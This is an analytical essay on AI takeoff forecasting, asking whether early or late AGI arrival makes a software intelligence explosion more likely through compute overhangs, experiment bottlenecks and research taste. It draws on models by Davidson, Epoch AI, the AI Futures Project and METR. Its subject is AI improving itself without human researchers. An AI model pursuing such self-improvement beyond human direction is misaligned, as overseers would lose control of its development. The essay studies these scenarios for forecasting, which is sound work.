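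*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) explains that the data behind all such estimates are poor. One common approach measures research effort by the number of published papers, but deciding which papers count is hard. For example, language models use a technique inspired by work on computer vision, so counting only papers on language leaves out some of the effort. Counting outside research might raise r, because academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models as 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21.

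### Scarce computation for experiments

A larger problem is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use chips. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* acknowledges that its simple model assumes all progress comes from thinking. If experiments matter and don't come to need much less computing power, the model overstates the case for runaway self-improvement.

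Ho and Whitfill estimate how large the correction could be. Companies spend roughly two thirds of their research money on computation and one third on people. Under a standard assumption about how the two combine, a 1% increase in labour alone raises research input by only a third of a percent. So they divide r by three if AI labour grows but the supply of chips doesn't. This lowers their estimate for language models from 1.89 to about 0.6, and all their other estimates also end up below 1.

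This assumes that labour can partly replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well it can, using the elasticity of substitution. If this elasticity is above 1, enough labour can make up for a fixed supply of computation. If it is below 1, the fixed supply limits research however many AI researchers there are, and an explosion would require improvements to get proportionally easier to find as software advanced. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because, if it were true, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion.

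A study of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek found that they shifted strongly towards computation between 2014 and 2024, as researchers' pay rose relative to the price of computation. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that when labour became twice as expensive relative to computation, the companies used about six times as much computation per employee.

But researchers may need experiments close to the size of the leading models, and those models have grown so quickly that each such experiment has become more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. Their model doesn't permit negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

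These opposite answers are both weak evidence. They come from the same 27 yearly observations, and both assume that every company always used a third as much computation for research as for training. That ratio is based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Assuming it especially weakens the second estimate, because it fixes the number of large experiments in advance.

Eth and Davidson offer several replies to the objection. AI researchers could catch mistakes before running experiments, choose the most informative ones, and stop each as soon as the result was clear. They could also work on methods that need little computation. And better software reduces the computation that experiments need. If a laptop could train a model as large as GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run that experiment.

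Reducing the compute each experiment needs helps less if experiments have to be run at the scale of the leading models. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms increase the effective compute behind the leading model and behind the experiments by the same proportion, so a company can run no more experiments at the leading model's scale than before. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether results from small models hold for large ones. OpenAI did predict some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

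The history of algorithms gives less reason to expect runaway self-improvement. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold was independent of scale. If most gains appear only as models use more computation, researchers with a fixed stock of chips may run out of improvements sooner than the past record suggests.

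Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much each group discovers. Until someone does, their threefold correction is a reasonable middle case. It would leave r above 1 only if AI got much more out of each experiment than people do.

### Efficiency, capability and the steps AI cannot do

Most of these models treat a better AI as equivalent to more copies of the same AI. Ord notes that they describe an efficiency explosion more than an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, objects that this assumption implies enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

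His alternative model, from October 2026, divides AI research into tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of computation does on them. The model counts doing a task better as efficiency, although most people would call it capability.

An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster but then has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same computation has to cover more tasks, and the total supply of AI labour doesn't grow. Each has its own version of r, and both must be above 1.

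For efficiency, Tadepalli divides a growth rate of 0.92 a year by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86, and gets 1.07 (range 0.45 to 2.52). For capability, he uses the length of task that AI completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people, and that software accounts for a little under half of the trend. This gives 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22).

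When Tadepalli varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases, which he stresses is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of cases, and its growth rate was by far the largest source of uncertainty. His model leaves out the computation used for experiments, so a shortage of it could prevent an explosion even if both conditions hold. The model also leaves out AI with better research taste than any person, which could make an explosion more likely and is central to the AI Futures Project's model.

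The same model shows how much the tasks AI can't do would limit the speed of research. Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks, and people move to the remaining 10%. If no task can substitute for another, research can become at most ten times faster, however many chips are available. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about substitution, the limit is about 370 times. Either speedup would be dramatic, but progress can keep accelerating only if the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking.

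The capability estimate may be too optimistic because it assumes that the tasks hardest for AI are the ones that take people longest. But choosing a research direction can take an hour and still be very difficult. AI's poor result in Owen and Bye's test suggests that inventing new methods may be one of the last steps to be automated. Eth and Davidson reply that automation frees people to concentrate on whatever steps remain. This speeds up research, but the steps people still do limit how fast it can go.

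METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note by two researchers at an organisation that evaluates AI, also considers shortages of data, of computation and of skills outside particular kinds of research. The researchers find no overwhelming evidence for any of these limits and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. One of them, Whitfill, also co-wrote the two papers that make the strongest case for the experiment bottleneck.

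### What could differ between 2028 and 2060

Several of these quantities could plausibly depend on when AGI arrives:

- **The value of r.** By 2060 researchers will probably have used up more of the easy improvements, although a new kind of AI could open up others.
- **The room left for better software.** This is the gap between the first AI able to do all AI research and the best that software could ever achieve on the same chips.
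- **The stock of chips.** It determines how many AI researchers a company can run at the start and how many experiments they can do.
- **The size of experiments.** If leading models need a smaller share of a company's computation, researchers can run more experiments at full scale.
- **The generation time.** A company might need months to train each new model, or it might have AI that learns continually and rarely needs retraining.
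- **The steps AI cannot do when the loop begins.** AI research might become fully automatic years before AGI or only when AGI arrives.

Other conditions don't depend on when AGI arrives. Progress on a fixed stock of chips accelerates only if software improves faster than the effort required for further improvements grows, and a singularity requires generation times to approach zero. The physical limit on what software can do with a given chip is also the same whenever AGI arrives.

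How well thinking can replace experiments is harder to classify. It might be a lasting feature of AI research or change with researchers' methods. Even if it never changes, AGI's arrival date could be evidence about it, because AI would have done less to speed up AGI's arrival if a shortage of chips had limited research all along.

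## Why early arrival may make an explosion more likely

AGI might arrive early because it was easy to build, because AI already helped a lot in building it, or because an explosion in AI research came first and produced it. Each explanation would make early arrival evidence for an explosion, but each depends on assumptions that could be false even if AGI came early.

### AGI might be easy to build

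If AGI is only a little more capable than today's AI, developers will reach it soon, and AI will go quickly from being useful to being able to do everything. Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy quantifies this. It starts by estimating what share of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, AI could do at each level of effective compute in the largest training run. Davidson's best guess is that AI could do 20% of these tasks after a training run of 10^32 operations using 2020 algorithms, and 100% after a run of 10^36.

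Effective compute therefore has to grow by a factor of 10,000 to get AI from 20% to 100%. Davidson thought any factor from 10 to 100,000,000 was plausible, because the evidence was thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guessed that two more increases of that size might be enough, which would make the factor about 100,000. Extrapolating from the relation between brain size and IQ in people gave a factor of only about 100.

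The model then calculates how long this growth takes. Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of software efficiency, the computation a dollar buys, and the dollars a company spends. Davidson expected human effort alone to roughly triple this product each year, so a 10,000-fold increase would take about eight years. AI shortens that time by doing some of the research. Once AI can do half the tasks in a field, people can concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles output. Output could rise as much as eightfold if AI did so much work on its half that it partly made up for the shortage of human work. In Davidson's simulations, AI's help made the move from 20% to 100% automation about 2.5 times as fast.

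He ran the model with two sets of assumptions about how much training AGI needs. The takeoff times in the table leave out simulations that did not reach AGI by 2100.

| Result in Davidson's 2023 simulations | Median requirement of about 10^36 | Median requirement of about 10^31 |
|---|---|---|
| Median year when AI can automate all cognitive tasks | 2043 | 2033 |
| Years from 20% to 100% of all cognitive tasks, median | 2.9 | 1.7 |
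| The same, 10th percentile | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Years from 20% to 100% of tasks in AI software and chip research, median | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| The same, 10th percentile | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Lowering the requirement brings AGI forward by about a decade and cuts the median takeoff time by around 40%. Takeoff is shorter partly because a low requirement limits the gap between the 20% and 100% levels. It is also shorter because companies reach the 20% level while their largest training runs still use a small share of the world's chips. They can then close much of the remaining gap just by increasing that share, which Davidson thought they could triple every year until it could grow no further.

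The last two rows bear most directly on an intelligence explosion, and they show a small effect. The median falls by about seven months, and the fastest tenth of simulations are no faster. So Davidson's results are better evidence that easy AGI would spread quickly through the economy than that it would take over AI research quickly. Part of the effect also comes from correlations he chose himself. He set the simulations to pair low requirements with a small distance from 20% to 100% and with fast growth in investment, and he thinks he probably made the correlations between his inputs too strong.

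Progress since then has been faster than Davidson assumed. In his model, software efficiency doubled every two and a half years, whereas METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) starts from a fivefold gain each year, or a doubling about every five months. He also expected investors to realise in about 2034 how valuable AI was. Scott Alexander already thought that date far too late when he reviewed the model for Astral Codex Ten later in 2023. Davidson and Houlden now estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year.

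At that rate, a factor of 10,000 takes four years instead of eight, even without extra help from AI. The faster rate also brings AGI closer. Davidson started from a training run of 3 × 10^24 operations, and getting from there to 10^36 takes about 23 years at the old rate but less than 12 at the new one. The AI Futures Project reported in December 2025 that Davidson's model, with newer data on chips and algorithms, gives a median date for AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

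All these times end when AI can do everything people can, and most of an explosion would come later. Alexander's review includes a rough calculation of what might happen after that point. If 20,000 researchers now need two years to double software efficiency, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Suppose the work needed for a doubling has risen a hundredfold by the time AGI arrives, to 4 million researcher-years. If training AGI took 10^32 operations over four months, a tenth of the chips used for training could run 100 million copies of it, each as productive as a human researcher. If the work could be divided perfectly among them, the copies would finish the next doubling in about two weeks.

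The same arithmetic gives a case in which AGI comes early and no explosion follows. If training AGI took only 10^28 operations and each copy needed as much compute to run as before, a tenth of the chips would run 10,000 copies, half the number of human researchers. Davidson warned that AGI this easy to train might not speed up research much at first. This case now looks unlikely. If effective compute has grown tenfold a year since early 2023, the largest training runs passed 10^28 operations around the middle of 2026 without producing AGI.

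A more serious difficulty is that AGI can be near for two reasons. Each improvement in AI may be easy to make, or only a few improvements may remain, each of them hard. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, relies on the first when it argues that harder improvements would mean both a later AGI and a slower takeoff.

AGI could be two years away because it needs eight more improvements that take three months each, or because it needs two that take a year each. If AI far beyond human ability needs another eight improvements after AGI, it would arrive two years after AGI in the first case and eight years after in the second, unless AGI itself changes the pace. The early date is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which one we are in.

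Whether AGI changes the pace of progress depends on bottlenecks that have little to do with how easy it was to build. Alexander tried different settings in Davidson's model and found that most of them changed the date of AGI but still produced an explosion. The two exceptions were a setting in which extra researchers working at the same time added almost nothing, and one in which research had to wait for the tasks that AI could not do. He thought both were hard to reconcile with ordinary economic data, but conceded that nobody has observed an economy with 100 million AI researchers. Under either setting, an AGI that was easy to build would arrive early and then improve at an unremarkable pace.

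### AI might already be speeding up research

The strength of AI's help is a separate matter from the distance to AGI. If AI speeds up research a great deal before it can do all of it, AGI will come sooner, and the same strong feedback may continue afterwards. The AI Futures Project's model is the most detailed version of this argument, and it divides the future into three stages:

1. AI takes over coding. This stage ends with the Automated Coder.
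2. AI catches up with people in research taste. This stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher.
3. AI improves itself without human researchers, until it either approaches the limits of intelligence or has to wait for more computing power.

The same loop operates in every stage. Coding labour and chips together determine how many experiments a company completes, and research taste determines how much it learns from each one. Multiplying the two gives research effort, R. Software efficiency, S, then grows according to

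dS/dt = R × S^(1−β)

where β again measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Better software raises effective compute, which improves the AI's coding and research taste, and the loop starts again.

By the third stage, faster coding adds little because experiments are waiting for chips. The fastest explosions therefore depend on taste. Let m be the number of times research taste doubles each time software efficiency doubles. If m is larger than β, taste improves faster than research gets harder, and progress accelerates without any more chips or better coding. The length of each doubling of research speed, compared with the one before, is

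2^(β/m − 1)

Eli Lifland's median estimates in December 2025 were 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m. On these estimates, each doubling of software would raise the research effort needed to sustain the same growth rate by 24%, but would improve taste by only 19%. Each doubling of research speed would then take about 20% longer than the last.

The estimates were very uncertain, though. In 38% of simulations, successive doublings got shorter through research taste alone. In 17%, they got shorter at least as quickly as in the group's earlier model for the scenario *AI 2027*, where each doubling took roughly 0.7 times as long as the one before. The share with feedback this strong rose from 17% to 35% when the forecasters counted only simulations that reached a "superhuman coder" in 2027. A superhuman coder is AI that could replace a company's coding staff even if every coder were as good as the best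 one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies.

By Bayes' rule, simulations with such strong feedback were about 2.6 times as likely as the rest to reach this milestone in 2027. If the model were right, early arrival would be fairly good evidence of strong feedback, although most of the early simulations did not have it. A year without the milestone would be much weaker evidence against strong feedback. For instance, if a tenth of all simulations reached the milestone in 2027, 15% of the others would have strong feedback, compared with 17% of all simulations.

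The group gives two causes for this pattern. The first is that some of the model's inputs strengthen the effect of automation both before and after the superhuman coder, just as the argument implies. The second is a correlation that the forecasters built into the simulations, so that when AI improves quickly at coding, it also tends to improve quickly at research taste.

This second cause greatly weakens the result as evidence. The forecasters assumed that coding and taste go together, so the simulations can't confirm that they do, and an unknown part of the rise from 17% to 35% comes from that assumption. Running the model again without the correlation would show how much of the rise remains.

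The assumption is reasonable, since a better general learner should improve at both, but there is also evidence against it. The models in Owen and Bye's test were already skilled at coding and still fell far short of a training method that people invented. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, has said he is not sure the link between early dates and fast takeoffs is right.

In the model, the arrival date also directly affects the speed of takeoff. In one run, AI went from Automated Coder to superintelligence in 2.7 years. When one of the model's builders slowed the growth of coding ability so that the Automated Coder arrived at the start of 2040, the transition took a little over four years. It took the same time when he slowed that growth in a different way and the Automated Coder arrived a month earlier. This is probably mainly because companies in the model add chips more slowly by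 2040. Early arrival would then make a fast takeoff more likely even if it were no evidence of how strong the feedback was.

Earlier versions of the model let a company benefit from better algorithms without waiting to train a new AI with them. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed the model to simulate the training run, which slowed takeoff and made very fast takeoffs less likely.

At the same time, Lifland slightly raised his estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves, which has the opposite effect. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, suspected that the model leaves out further delays in real research, and gave a 25% chance that these would make the transition from Automated Coder to TED-AI take at least six months.

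In February 2026, METR published a model by Thomas Kwa in which AI helps research a lot and full automation is close at an early date, but progress still doesn't run away. We can use this case to test the argument. The model is simpler, with 8 inputs instead of 33. AI's share of research tasks approaches 100% but never reaches it, and people do the remainder. At 99% automation, people can put 100 times as much work into each remaining task.

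This help raises research output by less than it seems to, because research also needs chips. Kwa raises research labour to a power between about 0.1 and 0.35. A hundredfold increase in labour therefore multiplies research output by only about 1.6 to 5, and growth in computing power contributes more than growth in labour.

The model's median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032. By 2035, most simulations have 300 to 3,000 times as much research output as at the start of 2026, and software has become between a thousand and 10 million times more efficient. That efficiency gain works out at between 2 and 6 times a year. The starting rate is five times a year, which would give a factor of about 2 million over the same nine years. The huge increase in research therefore mostly keeps progress near its present pace as improvements get harder to find.

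In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra describes a similar view of science in general. She suspects that many people who expect AGI soon but aren't worried about it think AI may be needed just to keep research from slowing down.

Kwa's model is weak evidence that this will happen. He chose conservative assumptions, left out research taste, and warned that takeoff could be faster if AI developed much better taste than people. But the model shows that the argument from early arrival needs an extra premise, that AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty of further progress. AI can help enough to bring nearly full automation by 2032 without meeting that condition.

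### An explosion might come before AGI

In both arguments so far, AGI's early arrival is a sign of something that could later cause an explosion. Early arrival could also be the result of an explosion that has already begun, since one could start as soon as AI takes over AI research, even if AI is still poor at most other work.

Suppose AGI would arrive in 2040 at the ordinary pace of progress, but AI takes over all AI research in 2030 and progress then becomes ten times faster. The remaining ten years of progress would take one year, and AGI would arrive in 2031. If AGI arrived early for this reason, the early date would be much stronger evidence of an explosion than if AGI had merely been easy to build.

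AI research is a plausible field to automate first, partly because companies have so much code to train on. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* notes that the work seldom requires handling physical objects, and that AI researchers know their own tasks better than they know other people's. AI companies also face fewer regulations when they use AI in their own work than when they sell it to hospitals or banks.

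*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* takes this further. It predicts that AI will take over AI research fairly steadily, and other intellectual work, such as teaching or writing novels, more suddenly afterwards. For a year or two, companies would put their best people into improving AI's research skills, and public models would be much worse at unrelated tasks than they could be. Davidson and Houlden expect a software intelligence explosion at about the time AI surpasses the best people in broad areas of science and engineering, so AGI would arrive during the explosion or soon after it.

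This would also help explain why a late arrival might be followed by a slower explosion. Forethought distinguishes three loops in which AI could improve AI, through better software, better chip designs, and more chip production. The software loop is the fastest, and AI will probably be able to run it first. If that loop can sustain an explosion by itself, it will probably do so early and produce AGI. If AGI still hasn't arrived by 2045, the software loop was probably too weak, and any later explosion would have to depend more on chip production. Forethought therefore expects a slower takeoff if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2035 than if this happens by the end of 2027, and a still slower one if it takes until 2045.

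Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* gives a reason to doubt that AI research will be automated before other jobs. Besides reasoning, most of a researcher's tasks require the AI to act independently, work with images and other media as well as text, and stay coherent over long projects. By the time AI can do all of this, it should be able to do most other jobs too. If that is right, the fully automated researcher and AGI will arrive at about the same time, so an intelligence explosion could not produce AGI, though it could still follow it.

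Epoch AI's argument is strongest against the idea that companies could fully automate research years before other work. But an explosion might not require full automation. AI that did nine-tenths of AI research could speed it up a great deal while still being unable to edit a video or run a negotiation. The explosion-first route therefore remains possible, but with a smaller explosion, because the research tasks that people still did would limit the acceleration until AI could do them too.

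The date alone also can't show that AGI came by this route. A company might reach AGI in 2030 by spending enormous sums on chips and training data, with AI doing much of the coding and people still choosing every research direction. In that case, no explosion would have preceded AGI, and the early date would not mean that one was about to start. The time between the automation of AI research and AGI would be more informative. If ten years' worth of progress happened in one year, progress clearly accelerated, whether in 2030 or 2050.

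Even an explosion that produces AGI might not last. Davidson and Houlden think that after AI takes over all AI research, software could improve by the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range and AGI requires five years' worth of that progress, the explosion would make AGI arrive early but use up most of the available gains in doing so.

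## Why late arrival may make an explosion more likely

If AGI arrives in 2050, its developers will probably have far more computer chips than they would have had in 2028. They could therefore run far more copies of it on AI research at once. A late AGI might then start a bigger burst of progress than an early one, even if it had been harder to build.

### Chips that pile up

Forecasters call these spare chips a compute overhang, meaning computing power that already exists when AGI becomes possible, beyond what it took to build. A formula from Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026) uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a rough idea of how much an overhang could matter. It makes the speed of software progress proportional to

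(research labour)^0.55 × (chips used for research)^0.45

Suppose a company has 10,000 human researchers when AGI arrives in 2030, and enough chips to run the equivalent of a million more. Its research labour rises about 100-fold, and software progress becomes 100^0.55, or about 13, times as fast. Now suppose AGI arrives in 2050, when the company has the same human staff and 100 times as many chips. Labour rises 10,000-fold, and progress becomes about 160 times as fast. (The extra chips also allow more experiments, but they were already doing that before AGI arrived.)

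Nobody has tested the formula on anything like a 10,000-fold increase in labour. If research depends strictly on experiments, most of the extra copies would have nothing useful to do.

The example also assumes that a copy of AGI needs the same number of chips in 2050 as in 2030. But AGI may be late because it needs more computation, and if each copy needed 100 times as many chips, the advantage would disappear. The advantage therefore depends on the number of chips relative to what AGI requires. If developers lack only computing power, they will build AGI about as soon as somebody can afford the training run, with little computing power left over. If they lack an idea, the supply of chips can keep growing while they look for it.

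A large stock of chips also allows a company to build the first AGI with less efficient algorithms. Suppose training AGI would take 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms, Davidson's median estimate in 2023. A company with enough chips for a training run of 10^28 operations would need algorithms 10^8 times as efficient as those of 2020, while a company with enough for 10^31 operations would need them to be only 10^5 times as efficient. The second company's AGI could therefore find a thousandfold improvement that the first company had to find before it had AGI.

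But if the first company succeeds in 2032 and the second in 2050, software in the second case has improved much less in much more time. Either improvements are harder to find in that case or people have put less effort into finding them. If they are harder to find, AIs doing the research will have the same trouble. An inefficient first AGI leaves more room for improvement, but its late arrival may be a sign that improvement is difficult.

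Daniel Kokotajlo raised both considerations in December 2025, when he explained why he doubted the link between early dates and fast takeoffs in the AI Futures Project's model. Part of him thought that takeoff on longer timelines should be "extremely fast", because many chips would have accumulated and the first methods to reach the relevant thresholds would use them inefficiently. He gave no calculation and said he wanted to think about it more. He also thought such a late date unlikely, and gave about a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

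The model gives some reason to doubt this intuition. An Automated Coder that arrives in 2040 has more chips than one that arrives around 2030, but takeoff in the model was still slower, probably because the stock of chips was growing more slowly by then. People will already have found many of the improvements that a ten-year-old stock makes possible, whereas new chips allow experiments nobody could run before.

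Growth in spending on AI computing will almost certainly slow before 2040. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If its spending kept quadrupling every year, it would rise from about $40 billion a year to about $10 trillion in four years. Chips also wear out or become obsolete, so the stock of chips grows only if companies keep buying them.

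### OpenAI's argument for arriving early

In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, applied the same reasoning to early arrival. He wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many people at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. They expected a slower takeoff if AGI came soon, because fewer spare chips would have piled up by then. A slower takeoff would give people more time to learn how to make AI safe.

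According to the essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an overhang could grow suddenly if computing technology improved, investors provided a great deal of new money, or a government banned large training runs while companies went on buying chips. The essay also says that longer timelines might make AI safer in other ways, and that these gains could outweigh the danger of a faster takeoff. That is a reason not to hurry, but it doesn't change the claim that later arrival would make takeoff faster.

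In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, Garrison Lovely raises a different objection, based on Altman's later plans to expand chip production. By Altman's own reasoning in 2023, a larger supply of chips makes the transition to AGI more dangerous. Lovely's objection is mainly about OpenAI's consistency, since fewer chips could still mean a slower takeoff whatever Altman does. But it also exposes a practical weakness in the argument. Companies racing to build AGI buy chips to do it, so even if AGI arrives early, they may already have created the overhang they hoped to avoid.

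But companies would already be using those chips to run earlier AI, which would make AI more useful before AGI arrived and takeoff more gradual. An overhang speeds up takeoff only if AGI can do much more with the same chips than the AI just before it. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that OpenAI has come to expect AGI through steady, incremental improvements. If that is right, each generation of AI would be able to do a little more of the research, and no single system would suddenly put all the chips to a new use, whether AGI arrived in 2028 or 2050.

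### How much the chips matter

The overhang argument is stronger if AI progress depends mainly on chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives some reason to think it doesn't. He writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what AI models can do. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set performance records. A reply in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest models could still have used more.

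Davidson's 2023 model started from a training run of 3 × 10^24 operations, and a run of 10^26 operations is about 33 times as large. If effective compute grew tenfold a year from early 2023 to the middle of 2026, it rose about 3,000-fold, and better algorithms would account for the remaining factor of about 100. This is only a rough check, because the figures come from different models and measure progress in different ways.

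If an advanced model can be trained cheaply, a shortage of training chips is less likely to be the reason AGI is late. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2050, the more likely explanation is that algorithms stopped improving so quickly, which would make a software intelligence explosion less likely.

Chips would still matter for running copies of AGI and for experiments. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits his view of algorithms, since researchers need experiments to find better ones. In Greenblatt's formula, 100 times as many research chips make software progress about eight times as fast with no extra labour.

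Some algorithms also work well only in large training runs, so part of what looks like better software may come from having more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this weakens the case for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips but thinks the effect is small. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The older algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new algorithms look about three times as efficient. When tested at the 2025 scale, they are 2.5 times as efficient.

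The correction is small because the company compares models only a year apart. It would be much larger for an algorithm discovered years before anyone could use it at full scale. Davidson is guessing at how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would show whether he is right. If he is, slow growth in chips by 2050 would hinder an explosion less than the history of algorithms suggests.

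### A method nobody has found yet

A late AGI might also run on a new kind of algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) expects present language models never to reach superintelligence. He thinks a different method could go from seeming irrelevant to reaching it in zero to two years, with zero to 30 person-years of research. He says the scenario *AI 2027* has millions of person-years of research for the same step.

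Byrnes's evidence that such a method exists is the human brain. Eight billion people have basically the same brain design, and any of them can learn industrial design without anyone first redesigning the brain. The brain's design also has to fit into a fairly small genome. He infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train an AI with this core to human level, using about a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022.

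Byrnes expects that little research would be needed to get from the first impressive version of a brain-like AI to superintelligence, because of how such an AI would learn. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human writing, which makes them useful early but gives them little help in going beyond what people know. An AI that learned as the brain does would have to work things out for itself. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, an AI that mastered board games by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled human player took a lot of work, but going far beyond it took little more. Most of the research on the new method would therefore take place while it still looked worse than a language model and hardly anyone was using it.

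Byrnes attributes his disagreement with most AI safety researchers to his premise that language models won't scale to superintelligence. But someone could accept that premise and still expect the method that replaces them to improve gradually. The argument for a sudden leap depends more on his claim that once the new method does anything impressive, nothing slow or difficult remains. Christiano's reasoning suggests the opposite, because somebody should be able to build a slightly worse version first. Byrnes replies that a gradual takeoff needs some particular obstacle that lets the method show promise but keeps it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. That is fairly weak evidence that no such obstacle exists, since few people could name the obstacles to a method nobody has invented.

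One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suggests that computing power is a likely obstacle. The commenter expects a new method to work first in an inefficient form on a huge cluster of chips, as new methods usually do, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The commenter also expects this early version to automate large parts of AI research. Takeoff would then be less sudden than Byrnes expects but involve more recursive self-improvement.

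Another objection in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* is based on researcher Beren Millidge's view that machine learning has already discovered much of how the cortex works. If so, language models may already contain much of the core that Byrnes is looking for, and a single discovery would add less.

Byrnes also concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have happened years earlier. He gives the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when he wrote, as an example of a problem that might have an elegant solution and still take a long time to solve. He expects language models to help find the new method only in the way that ordinary research software does. But if Patel is right that AI will soon equal the best human AI researchers, language models may find the method themselves, and it may come early.

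The leap he describes also isn't necessarily an intelligence explosion, because he doesn't think it needs AI to improve AI. He expects AI to become good at AI research along the way, but thinks this would only shorten a period that was already short. An explosion could still follow. If human-level AI can run on a single gaming card, existing chips could run hundreds of millions of copies as soon as somebody had the method. This overhang would be large even in 2028, and larger in 2050.

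### What else a late date might mean

Late arrival could instead mean that good ideas are running out. Suppose that by 2050 people need eight years to double software efficiency. If AGI makes research 160 times as fast, the next doubling takes about 18 days. But if each later doubling takes one and a half times as long as the one before, software becomes 32 times as efficient in about eight months, and the next 32-fold gain takes another five years. Whether this counts as an intelligence explosion depends partly on the definition. AI progress would be many times faster than before, but it would soon begin to slow. So a large stock of chips could make a brief burst of progress more likely without making a lasting runaway more likely.

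Growth in chips may also have slowed because investors lost interest or factories could not keep up. The overhang would then be smaller, and AI researchers would have fewer new chips for experiments during takeoff. AI might make up for the shortage by automating chip production. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project thinks that, once automated chip design and manufacturing are taken into account, AI is quite unlikely to take more than five years to go from Automated Coder to TED-AI, which would limit how slow a late takeoff could be.

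AGI might also be late because a few kinds of work are hard to automate. In that case AI could have been doing most AI research since the 2030s, and the large increase in labour would be spread over the years before AGI. Automating the last few tasks would then add little if people had been doing them quickly enough, but it could add a great deal if those tasks had been holding up every project.

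### Why the reason for delay matters

The same late date can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on what caused it.

| Why AGI came late | Chips beyond what AGI needs | What the delay suggests about further improvements | Likely effect on the chance of an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each advance was technically hard | Possibly many | They will probably be hard too | Lowers it, unless the stock of chips is very large |
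| Chips were scarce | Few | Little, though researchers may have used up many ways to save computation | Lowers it until the supply recovers |
| An idea was missing | Probably many | They may be easy once somebody has the idea | Raises it |
| Governments or companies paused | Many if companies kept buying chips, few if they stopped | Little | Raises it if chips piled up |

When chips are scarce, researchers have a strong incentive to make their algorithms efficient, so the first AGI would probably already be efficient and leave AI researchers less to improve in the software. A sudden recovery in the chip supply could still set off rapid progress later, but some of that progress would come from hardware.

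The case that late arrival makes an explosion more likely is strongest if AGI is late because researchers have not found a necessary idea. Chips and money accumulate while they look in the wrong places, and their failure to find the idea is only weak evidence of how hard it will be to improve on. But the new method might still need decades of refinement, as neural networks did.

The effect of a pause depends on what it restricts. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose slowing AI by moving chips from research on new capabilities to other work, such as serving customers. In their example, a company cuts research from 66% of its computing power to 20%. If the company then reversed the cut, it could immediately more than triple its research computation. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make software progress about 1.7 times as fast if labour were unchanged.

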